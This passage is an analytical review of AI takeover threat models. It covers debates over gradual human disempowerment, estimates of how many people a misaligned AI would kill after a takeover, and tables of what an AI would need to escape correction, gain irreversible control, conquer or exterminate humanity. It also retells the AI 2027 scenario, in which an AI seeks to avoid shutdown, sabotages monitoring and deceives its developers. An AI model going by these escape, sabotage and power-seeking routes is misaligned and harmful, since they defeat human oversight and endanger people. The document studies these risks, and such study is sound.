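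This is persuasive only if people feel the harm before reversing it becomes too expensive. In the invented country, reversal would cost the government $60 billion in year 6 and more than twenty times as much in year 15. If the years between were prosperous, voters would have little reason to accept even the smaller bill. But the government could keep that bill down cheaply by training operators and practising shutdowns from the start.

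The critic's strongest objection is that a few people would probably end up with extreme power while everyone else lost theirs. If people no longer earned wages, they would still own companies, land and computers, so the income from AI would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. The critic finds it hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies, advised by truthful AI, would let themselves lose control as well, and guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

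One of the paper's authors, who cautioned that the others might disagree, has replied to similar objections that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, and that a chief executive who stopped a harmful practice would not stop competitors from continuing it. The author added that politicians often leave harmful systems in place because their own incentives are bad, and that truthful advisers would not be enough because much of the damage could come from AI that pursued profit ruthlessly without lying outright. These are good reasons to expect owners to govern badly, but they do less to explain how every owner would lose the power to govern.

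The critic then tries to supply the missing explanation. Suppose about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and the most competitive AIs spend some of their resources on pointless projects of their own. People who tolerate this get ahead, adopt beliefs that excuse it and choose AIs that play down the danger. More careful investors keep some control, but they start fewer AI companies and their share shrinks. The critic found this story more convincing than expected. However, it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned, and the critic suspects that millions of AI researchers would either fix the misalignment or turn out to be sabotaging the work. Sabotage would bring back the familiar threat of AI that seeks power.

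The critic also objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. The critic argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make better decisions for them, so refusing to hand over could be a grave mistake. In his review, Aschenbrenner similarly thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so any AI they allowed to take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. Living under it might be like seeing a political party you dislike win an election.

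Carlsmith disagreed because he expected that in most such cases people would want to stop the process and be unable to. He accepted that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right if people chose it knowing what they were doing. Kulveit and colleagues answered that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough, since well-behaved systems could still serve companies and states that had stopped needing people.

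Handing decisions over to an AI would be far less worrying if the AI would give them back whenever people asked, because the handover would stay easy to reverse. But people would have to rely on the AI's promise without being able to enforce it. They could test the promise by taking back part of the grid every few years, as long as they still had trained operators to run it.

### Is it a defeat if nobody wins?

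Karnofsky defines defeat as all people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. That definition does not fit a society that gave up its influence through thousands of sensible decisions to buy AI services. There would also be no obvious winner, since the AIs might have no shared aim, might never have sought power and might still be competing for customers.

It seems right to call it a defeat when AI systems hold the power and people cannot get it back, even if the systems never planned to take it. In Carlsmith's example, chimpanzees lost control of their future although humans never planned a campaign against them. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of automated decision-making units, without assuming that the units cooperate, so a mass of competing programs could meet their definition of prepotence. Whether the systems had a motive would affect how people might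 prevent the loss of control, but not whether they could undo it.

The collapse that Kasirzadeh describes is harder to classify. If the AI systems broke down along with everything else, AI would have caused a catastrophe, but no AI would have control for people to take back. If a few owners kept their AI under control while everyone else became powerless, most of humanity would have lost to other people. The owners' ability to switch the AI off would matter under both Critch and Krueger's definition and the strict meaning of irreversible control, because a united humanity would include the owners. Everyone else would need to persuade or overthrow the owners, who would have the AI on their side.

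## What would happen to people after an AI takeover?

AI systems that gained irreversible control of the world could still treat the people they had defeated in different ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die, averaging over the ways a takeover could go. Adam Bales considers what the survivors would have lost.

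### The case for no survivors

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the basic argument for why an AI that is completely indifferent to people would kill them. Whatever such an AI wanted, more energy and material would let it do more, or do it sooner. People, and the plants and animals around them, contain usable energy and material. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight provides to that area in a day.

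Soares argues that the AI could harvest the living world as well as the Sun and the asteroids, because life is worth harvesting whenever it yields more energy than the harvest uses. This is a reply to the usual objection that the Sun and the asteroids hold vastly more resources. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze, so the AI might not need to touch people to kill them.

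MIRI's *The Problem*, which sets out the institute's position, describes machinery that copies itself so fast that its waste heat and pollution could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. People would matter to the AI about as much as crabgrass matters to builders on a construction site.

Soares adds that a civilisation that has built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. People alone might stand no chance against the AI, but a second superintelligence could be a real threat to it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter disagreed, arguing that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what the person needs to stay alive. That seems right for an AI that already runs the planet, but less so for one still building its first factories.

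An AI that could overpower people might prefer to trade with them. Economists have long held that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone who is worse, because each can specialise. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. People did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived, and turned surplus horses into glue. The remaining horses survive largely because some people like them. Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having people around would not kill them, but thinks nobody knows how to build one.

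MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Because that estimate already accounts for the chance that no takeover happens, their probability of extinction given a takeover must be at least as high.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt wrote his 2025 notes for Redwood Research because he thought the expected death toll was much higher than someone else believed, though people now cite them as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

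His numbers depend on how he defines takeover and extinction. In a takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, going flagrantly against their developer's intentions, and no other group of people controls them. It does not count as a takeover if human minds running on computers hold an appreciable share of the power. Extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. Death includes altering people without their consent so drastically that they become someone else, for example by rewiring every brain to approve of the AI. A person whose brain the AI scans and runs as a program still counts as alive if that person would accept this on reflection.

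AIs could kill people to win or stay in power, and failed takeover attempts along the way could also kill many. Greenblatt thinks the death toll from these causes could be anywhere from almost nobody to most people. It would probably be higher if the AIs were weaker, since they would find it harder to make sure of winning. But killing fewer people might help the AIs keep human allies for a while.

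Industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product, much as MIRI describes. The AIs might also want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. People feature heavily in AI training data, so an AI could end up with odd preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

| Cause of death | How many people it might kill | Chance of extinction |
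|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About a 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | About an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to the 25% that Greenblatt gives. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die from all causes. The expected share of people who die is therefore:

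25% + (75% × 35%) = 25% + 26% ≈ 51%

With eight billion people alive, that is about four billion deaths. This figure averages cases in which everyone dies with cases in which nearly everyone lives, so it does not mean he expects a takeover to kill four billion people.

### How much concern would be enough?

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that all people would die if the AIs had complete power and no reason to keep them alive. But he thinks a tiny reason might be enough for the AIs to spare them. An AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He expects this to delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

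An AI that delays loses resources because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, so Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use. Paul Christiano gave a similar estimate in his reply to Soares's post, between a billionth and a trillionth. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that to avoid the deaths of strangers, or even to treat fictional characters well.

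Survival might be grim if the AIs used this few resources to keep people alive. They could boil the oceans and destroy the living world while people sat in shelters. Leaving Earth intact would take more, though Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources.

He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least this slight motivation, and a 20% chance that it would not be enough:

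85% × 80% = 68%

Some AIs might care much more than this, and some might not want to expand quickly. Allowing for both brings the chance that expansion spares most people to about 75%, so the table lists a 25% chance that it doesn't.

AIs might be motivated to keep people alive by values they picked up in training, or by trade. An AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive. It might also make what decision theorists call an acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt later guessed that trade accounted for about 60% of his hope. The role of trade is hard to assess because it depends on the wishes of beings nobody has met.

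An AI's slight concern for people would not save them if it were so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss. It might not save them if several AIs were racing one another, either. A month hardly matters to a civilisation that will last for billions of years, but a delay that long could make one competitor lose most of its share. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI might also never get round to saving people, just as people and organisations seldom act on very minor wishes unrelated to their other work, even when those wishes would be very easy to fulfil.

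An AI that cared only slightly about people would be even less likely to spare them during the takeover than afterward. If it would give up only a billionth of its resources to spare them, it would not accept a 1% higher risk of losing everything to do so.

#### What "caring slightly" means

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that share to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not do this just because the share is small, in the same way that Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, does not give people $77, the same share of his wealth, just because he can afford to.

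A commenter under the Redwood Research notes argued that if an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be an entire galaxy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that decided separately what to do with each galaxy would always find something it preferred to preserving Earth.

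Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small share of whatever it has, however rich it becomes. He noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The Arnault example also partly supports him, because although Arnault may not send strangers $77, he presumably wouldn't kill one to gain $77, and an AI that blocked out the Sun would be doing something much closer to that. The estimate depends heavily on whether an AI would also distinguish between failing to help and doing harm, which is unknown.

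Yudkowsky and Soares reply further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. Suppose an AI acquired a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", among millions of other preferences. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes, the most numerous animals, as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would interfere too. Just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change it.

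Greenblatt's definition already counts drastic editing without consent as death, so the two sides largely agree about how bad such an outcome would be. They disagree about how often an AI's slight concern for humans would lead to it. Soares told Christiano he thought an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something rather like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation and discard the originals.

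### Higher estimates

One reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing Greenblatt's estimate of 85% with 15%, and changing nothing else in that step of his calculation, raises the chance that expansion kills a large share of people from about a third to nearly 90%.

Others expected the takeover itself to be deadlier. One argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus would remove all three. Another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by hacking or faking orders, then rebuild with the remaining robots. Greenblatt answered that a large nuclear war would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people. He also argued that coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that if an AI were quietly gaining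 power, killing people early would only provoke resistance.

Critics have responded that the leaders of a coup want people to rule over, while an AI might not. That difference is real, but an AI would still have a practical reason to keep people alive if it could not yet run its own power stations.

Greenblatt later became a bit less optimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people or do something equally bad to them, and about a 25% chance of an outcome effectively like extinction. Earlier, under Soares's post, he had given a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then cut it to about 20%. Revisions this large suggest that the figures are rough estimates.

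John-Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. His overall forecast for superintelligence, including the cases without a takeover, is a 63% chance that it kills under 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. The 89% follows if a takeover occurs in all of the last two groups, and about half of people die in the middle one:

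(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

Levin thinks an outcome where many people die but not everyone is unlikely, because people would fight back once the oceans began to boil. They would either beat the AI, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to keep deaths low until something overwhelms them, and then deaths rise steeply. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

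Levin's comparison to a crashing plane is loose, because a conqueror, unlike the plane, can stop partway if people surrender. Resistance would also matter less if the AIs had seized effectively all power before the oceans warmed, as Greenblatt's definition of takeover requires. Levin's better point is that the AI may not be rational. He argues that when today's AI systems defy people, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. Greenblatt's case for human survival relies on an AI that weighs consequences sensibly, but a deranged one might kill everybody even if doing so badly harmed its own interests.

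People well outside MIRI also believe there is a substantial risk of literal extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. If extinction required a takeover and Greenblatt's 25% estimate were correct, Hubinger's figure would imply a more than 40% chance of a takeover in that decade.

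Greenblatt and Levin both doubt that the answer should change what most people do about AI. People would lose control of their future whether a takeover killed 25% or 90% of them.

### What the survivors would have lost

The survivors could suffer any of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment: domination, incapacitation or disenfranchisement. Power over someone counts as domination only if it is illegitimate. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent to that power and benefit from it. On one view in political philosophy, the ability to control people illegitimately counts as domination even if nobody uses it. AI systems that ran armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in this sense without giving an order. Bales therefore concentrates on whether they would use their power.

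Incapacitation would damage people's daily lives, while disenfranchisement would end humanity's influence over civilisation as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki describe that influence as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. On their account, the danger comes when people permanently lose the means to revise those arrangements, and people do not lose their influence merely because AI does work they used to do.

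These losses can occur separately, as some of the outcomes that Greenblatt and Bales discuss show.

| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs hire people on good terms and ban a few dangerous technologies | Disputed, since people benefit but the AIs act for themselves | Little or none | Only if the AIs also want to direct civilisation |
| AIs take land and materials but give people no orders | Not actively | Severe if little is left | Likely |
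| People live in shelters while AIs strip the planet | Yes | Severe | Yes |
| People keep Earth and AIs settle the rest of the galaxy | Not necessarily | No | Yes, over nearly everything |

### Power over people and power to do things

One simple argument is that people will lose a great deal of power because AIs will gain a great deal, and whenever one party gains power, another loses it.

Bales shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses. Power over someone does come at that person's expense, at least when it is illegitimate, because nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated. But one person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients can do more as well. The standard reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and energy help with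 almost any goal. That reason concerns power to do things, so it does not follow that people must lose anything.

To repair the argument, somebody has to show either that AIs would also want power over people, or that they would harm people by gathering or using the power to do things.

According to Bales, AIs might want power over people in order to make them work for the AIs and to stop them from shutting the AIs down or building competitors. How much control the AIs sought would depend on their goals. An AI whose only aim is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to control civilisation. An AI that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might extract as much work as it could from people and treat even minor interference as a threat.

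Bales considers it an open question whether AIs will have such unlimited goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that systems that do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do, which is a reason to expect that AIs with more modest goals would not stay in charge.

### The Goldilocks zone

Even an AI with unlimited goals would want power over people only within a certain range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI below this range is too weak to dominate people, while one above it is so strong that it has no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them, so it would gain nothing by dominating them.

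If AI improves fairly steadily, it should at some point pass through a zone where it can overpower humanity but still needs human workers. But the zone might not exist, because any AI able to overpower humanity might already be able to do all of humanity's work. Bales points out that uneven abilities could create a zone anyway. An AI that commanded the world's armies but still needed people to repair its power stations would be well inside it, and Cotra takes this possibility seriously.

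An AI that grew out of the zone might lose interest in people and leave them alone, especially if its goals were modest, but it would also have lost a reason not to harm them. Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which two AI systems declare themselves the government and win a world war with the help of the people who accept their rule. The survivors live pleasantly, and many fall in love with AI companions whose purpose is to keep them calm. The AI rulers secretly build enough robots to run the economy without people, then turn the survivors into fuel and building material.

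Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*, suggested that machines might treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when this might happen. If AI systems sometimes fail, and people prefer to restore the ones that treat them well, good behaviour helps an AI survive and multiply. The incentive weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves, or if they become so numerous that people can restore only a few of them.

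An AI that finds people useful would not necessarily enslave them, even inside the zone. Bales notes that nations sometimes get what other nations produce by war and sometimes by trade, and that war can harm even the winner. People under attack would fight back with whatever AIs they still controlled, and might ally with other AIs against the attacker. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. It considers an AI that people can still punish, one that must compete with rivals for what people produce, and one with no rivals. The outcome is worst when a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that expects to live off human work for decades has a reason not to ruin the workers, but that reason disappears if it will soon replace them.

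Peaceful trade might still leave people under an AI's control. Bales mentions critics who accuse US-backed international lending institutions and China's Belt and Road programme of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. AIs could do the same, but someone would have to explain how this would lead to a severe loss of power, because the simple story of conquest by force does not.

### Losing out without being ruled

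The argument that people are made of useful atoms does not depend on a Goldilocks zone. An AI that took the farmland and the sunlight would incapacitate people even if it had no use for them, no fear of them and no wish to give them orders. Some ways of gaining resources leave others no worse off, such as a new mining technique that increases the supply for everyone. But easily reached resources are limited, and an AI that always wanted more would eventually compete with people for them.

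Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right to assume that AI will be radically more capable than people, have unlimited goals and pursue power without limit. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He is also sceptical of apocalyptic claims that lack strong evidence, though he does not argue for that attitude in the paper.

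He also describes a milder ending, in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. This could happen if the AIs cared a little about people, which is close to Greenblatt's hope, or if people had weapons destructive enough, and safe enough from a first strike, that taking Earth was not worth the risk of retaliation. Life on Earth could be very good, but humanity would have no say in almost everything that happened afterwards.

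Bales leaves partly open whether to call this disempowerment, because that depends on how bad it would be. If the AIs had moral status and vastly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have the larger say once they existed. He adds that this would not make it a good idea to create them.

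## How capable must AI be for each kind of defeat?

Settling the rest of the galaxy while leaving people the Earth would take a far more powerful AI than hiding on rented servers would. It would take more skill, but also enough copies of the AI, some robots and industry, help from people, cooperation from other AIs, and time to act before anyone stopped it.

No evaluator has measured these requirements for all four victory conditions. The table gives rough minimums, inferred from published scenarios and from incidents so far. A high level on one scale can often make up for a low level on another. For example, an AI would need few copies if it commanded an automated army, and few robots if millions of people obeyed it.

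| | Escape from correction | Irreversible control | Conquest | Extermination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill relative to human experts | Expert at hacking and hiding, possibly poor at the rest | Competent at most office work, and a decent lobbyist | Expert at hacking or persuasion if armies are automated, far beyond experts if they are not | Expert in one lethal field, then able to track down survivors |
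| Number of copies | From one to a few thousand | Millions, enough to do the work of the main institutions | Few if armies already run on AI, tens of millions otherwise | Few to start the killing, many to finish it |
| Robots and industry | None beyond other people's chips and electricity | None if people cannot live without the AI, otherwise enough force to stop them switching it off | Existing automated weapons, or millions of robots | Machines to hunt survivors, plus power stations and chip factories if the AI is to last |
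| Human helpers | Perhaps none who know what they are helping | Millions who carry on with their jobs | Commanders, or a faction that wants to win | Few knowing ones, but tens of millions of workers until machines replace them |
| Coordination among AIs | Copies of one model | None | AIs in rival armies must join in or stand aside | AIs that could protect people must fail or stand aside |
| Time before people react | Hours or weeks to get out, then no end to hiding | Years, with little need for secrecy | Months or years of preparation, then a short final stage | Weeks for a pathogen to spread unnoticed |

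### Why the requirements differ

Each condition requires different skills. An escaped AI has to be good at breaking into computers and avoiding detection, but it could be very bad at biology or diplomacy. To gain irreversible control, an AI needs to be competent at many tasks more than it needs to be brilliant, since people will hand over work whenever AI does it acceptably and cheaply. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, includes an AI that captures the American government through advice and favours. The forecast says its story would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

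The skill needed for conquest depends on how armies work at the time. Hacking might be enough against a force that runs on software. Against soldiers and nuclear missiles, AI would need much better weapons or strategy, and even those might not be enough. James D. Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other. If he is right, AI could defeat a nuclear state only through the people and systems that control its missiles. Extermination could begin with expertise in one lethal field, such as virology, but finding the last survivors would take quite different skills.

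One copy could start an escape, although about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together on the Hugging Face attack. To hold irreversible control, AI needs enough copies to do the work that people would otherwise have to take over again, which probably means millions across the world's governments and large companies. An AI already inside an army's command software can conquer with few copies, but one that has to design, build and direct its own forces needs an enormous number.

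An escaped AI can run on chips and electricity that people supply. Irreversible control requires either robots to guard the power stations or, without robots, people so dependent on AI that too few would survive shutting it down. AI can use existing weapons for conquest. Extermination requires machines that can reach people in bunkers and on remote islands, and the AI must also be self-sufficient if it is to outlive its victims.

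Human help is easiest to get for escape, since a cloud company that rents servers to an AI using a false name helps without knowing it. Institutional control depends on millions of people going to work and following the AI's advice. An AI attempting conquest needs the support of commanders or a desperate faction. Hardly anyone would knowingly help with extermination, which would also kill the workers who keep today's AI running, tens of millions of people by Cotra's guess.

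AIs that compete for customers can take over institutions without cooperating. Conquest without cooperation is harder, because AIs in opposing armies might fight each other. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says misaligned AIs from three different companies could probably cooperate, but he is unsure because it depends on how similar their goals are. In AI 2027, an American and a Chinese AI agree to support each other against people despite having somewhat different goals.

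An AI trying to exterminate humanity may have to overcome other AIs that protect people. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario's final massacre is far from certain to work if both sides have AI superpowers. Defenders with strong AI might detect a pathogen early or find a treatment in time. The attacker would then need to subvert those systems as well, which would make the difficulty of extermination much closer to that of conquest.

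Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but he notes in his Cold Takes essay that in civil wars people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win together. Conquest might therefore take years to prepare but be visible for only days. Slow institutional control hardly needs secrecy, because its early stages look like ordinary business and people may welcome them.

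### 100 million experts without bodies

Suppose there are 100 million copies of an AI, each as good as a human expert at whatever job it gets. They think at human speed, act only through computers, share one goal and can message one another. People built them for ordinary work and suspect nothing. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so:

100 million × 168 ÷ 40 = 420 million full-time workers

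That equals about 8% of Karnofsky's 5 billion people of working age, all of them experts but unable to do physical work.

These copies could escape correction almost at once. If 1% of them worked on it, they would equal 4.2 million full-time hackers, planners and fraudsters. But most of the 100 million could not leave. On AXRP, Lifland points out that the leading companies hold most of the world's AI chips, and that an AI could not take over many of the rest without somebody noticing. An AI that got out would also fall behind those still inside. So a small group might escape while the others stayed and behaved well.

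The AI copies would not have irreversible control on the first day, because people could cut the power and the copies could not turn it back on. They could gain that control over 10 or 15 years by doing most of the world's office work until nobody else knew how. Whether they could conquer humanity by force depends on who controls the weapons. If soldiers still steer most drones by remote control, as Paul Scharre described in 2025, the copies would have to win over the people who give the orders, but if software commands the weapons, the copies may already control them.

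Extermination would be the hardest kind of defeat for AIs to achieve. They could design a pathogen, but they would need human hands or automated laboratories to make it, and they could not search bunkers for survivors. Once the power station workers died, the AI copies would start losing power within days or weeks. Even if the AIs caused the worst disaster in history, some people could survive and outlast them.

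Now give the copies 50 million capable robots, each working 20 hours a day and spending the other four on charging and repairs:

50 million × 140 ÷ 40 = 175 million full-time manual workers

If each robot needs one copy to drive it, the remaining half of the copies can still do the work of 210 million office workers. By Cotra's guess, the robots outnumber the workers who sustain AI today, though Timothy B. Lee would doubt that they could do every essential job. The robots could guard a power station or switch it back on. This makes irreversible control possible in the strict sense, and AI could exterminate humanity without destroying itself. Conquest also becomes more likely, but 50 million robots scattered through warehouses and kitchens are not yet an army and can't stop a ballistic missile.

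In the AI 2027 scenario, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, building 50 million robots would take just over four years, or about two if output doubled annually.

The final case is a superintelligence without robots. It could easily escape, and officials might hand it control within months because it gives them better advice than anyone else does. It might also find a way around nuclear deterrence, but predictions here are very uncertain. AI 2027 compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Even the superintelligence in that scenario waits until it has robots before it kills anyone.

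A post on Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, offers a way to measure that physical gap. Its author asks what would happen to a sector's output if every human in it stopped work:

- At adequacy, machines can barely keep production going by themselves.
- At parity, losing the AIs would cost more output than losing the humans.
- At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left, as in chess, where a human partner is now dead weight.

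Farming has not even reached adequacy, because the tractors would stand idle without people. The author thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy in roughly five years. The production of AI, from power stations to chip factories, would follow as robots spread. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need at least adequacy in production. Once AI reaches supremacy in production, the author expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, so AI could trivially take over the world if it wanted to. By then the four conditions would be about equally hard to meet.

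### How many copies could data centres run?

Karnofsky reached several hundred million copies by assuming that the machines used to train the first human-level AI would then run it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the same idea in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which matches the chip clusters he expects by about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In AI 2027, OpenBrain, the fictional American company leading the race, runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed in September 2027.

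| Estimate | When it applies | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Same thinking time in human-speed copies | In full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | About 2036 | About 300 million | 1× | 300 million | 1.26 billion |
| Amodei, for each million instances | About 2027 | 1 million | 10–100× | 10–100 million | 42–420 million |
| AI 2027, one company | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50× | 15 million | 63 million |

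The newer estimates have far fewer copies, each doing much more work. At the top of Amodei's range, one million instances would match the 100 million experts in the worked example, and three million would match Karnofsky's population about nine years before he expected it. In the story, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power. If everyone else used theirs in the same way, the total would be equivalent to 75 million copies working at human speed.

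All three figures are forecasts about AI that can do an expert's whole job, not counts of copies running now. They also depend on how much computation each copy uses. Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes that a developer might run fewer, larger models or more, smaller ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, capacity grows tenfold in just under two years, and so would the number of copies if each used the same amount of computation as before.

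Speed also helps less than the last two columns suggest. A copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person still waits for a cell culture to grow or a minister to return a call. In AI 2027, a year of the copies' time passes every week, but their combined labour speeds up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Limits like this reduce the gains from adding copies as well as from speeding them up.

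### One story with several dates

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain is a few months ahead of a Chinese rival called DeepCent. The goals of its model, Agent-4, are to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks their memo on this to the press. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

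| Date in the story | What happens | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2027 | Staff could still shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor | None |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals and sabotages the monitoring | Escape from correction, inside the company |
| December 2027 | Politicians and generals start to rely on Agent-5, in the last month when people have any plausible chance of staying in control | Point of no return |
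| 2028 | Both countries' armed forces bring AI into their weapons programmes, and robot production reaches a million a month | Irreversible control, probably by the end of the year |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs merge into one system, and everybody knows that people would lose a fight | Conquest without a war |
| Mid-2030 | The AI releases biological weapons, then sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines | Extermination |

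The middle dates are debatable. In December 2027 almost nobody sees a reason to shut the AI down, but people probably still could if they tried, so a united humanity has not yet lost in the strict sense.

By that December, Agent-5 is already better than any human at every kind of mental work. Over the next two and a half years, it mostly gains robots, factories and authority, with a great deal of help from people. Displaced workers move in large numbers to special economic zones for very high pay. The AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories that will soon run without them.

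The long wait puzzled Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP. Lifland said he and his co-authors had no strong view on its exact length. In their story, the AI runs almost no risk that people will take back control, so it loses little by waiting until it is extremely sure that it can survive alone. He also doubted that it would hurry because distant galaxies are slowly moving out of reach. Filan's puzzlement is fair, because it is odd for an AI to be sure of its hold over people but unsure that its factories can sustain it. Lifland agreed that this might be a strange combination.

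He puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, though many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Up to 2029, the scenario describes what they thought AI could do to people who trusted it. The last row of the table also depends on the AI's goals.

### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and his coauthors have changed their forecasts several times, in both directions. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and 2027 was among the most likely single years. Around the start of 2026, the team moved its dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. They gave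 no new date for the destruction of humanity.

By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their forecasts earlier again. They now forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept improving faster than they expected, and coding agents had become far more useful in practice.

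The team's summer update brought the dates slightly closer again. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the story's pace. It also published a simple method of forecasting that a reader can check. Kokotajlo guesses that AI makes the companies' engineers 2 times as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

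log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from summer 2026, that gives spring 2028. The other members of the team chose different values, and all of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

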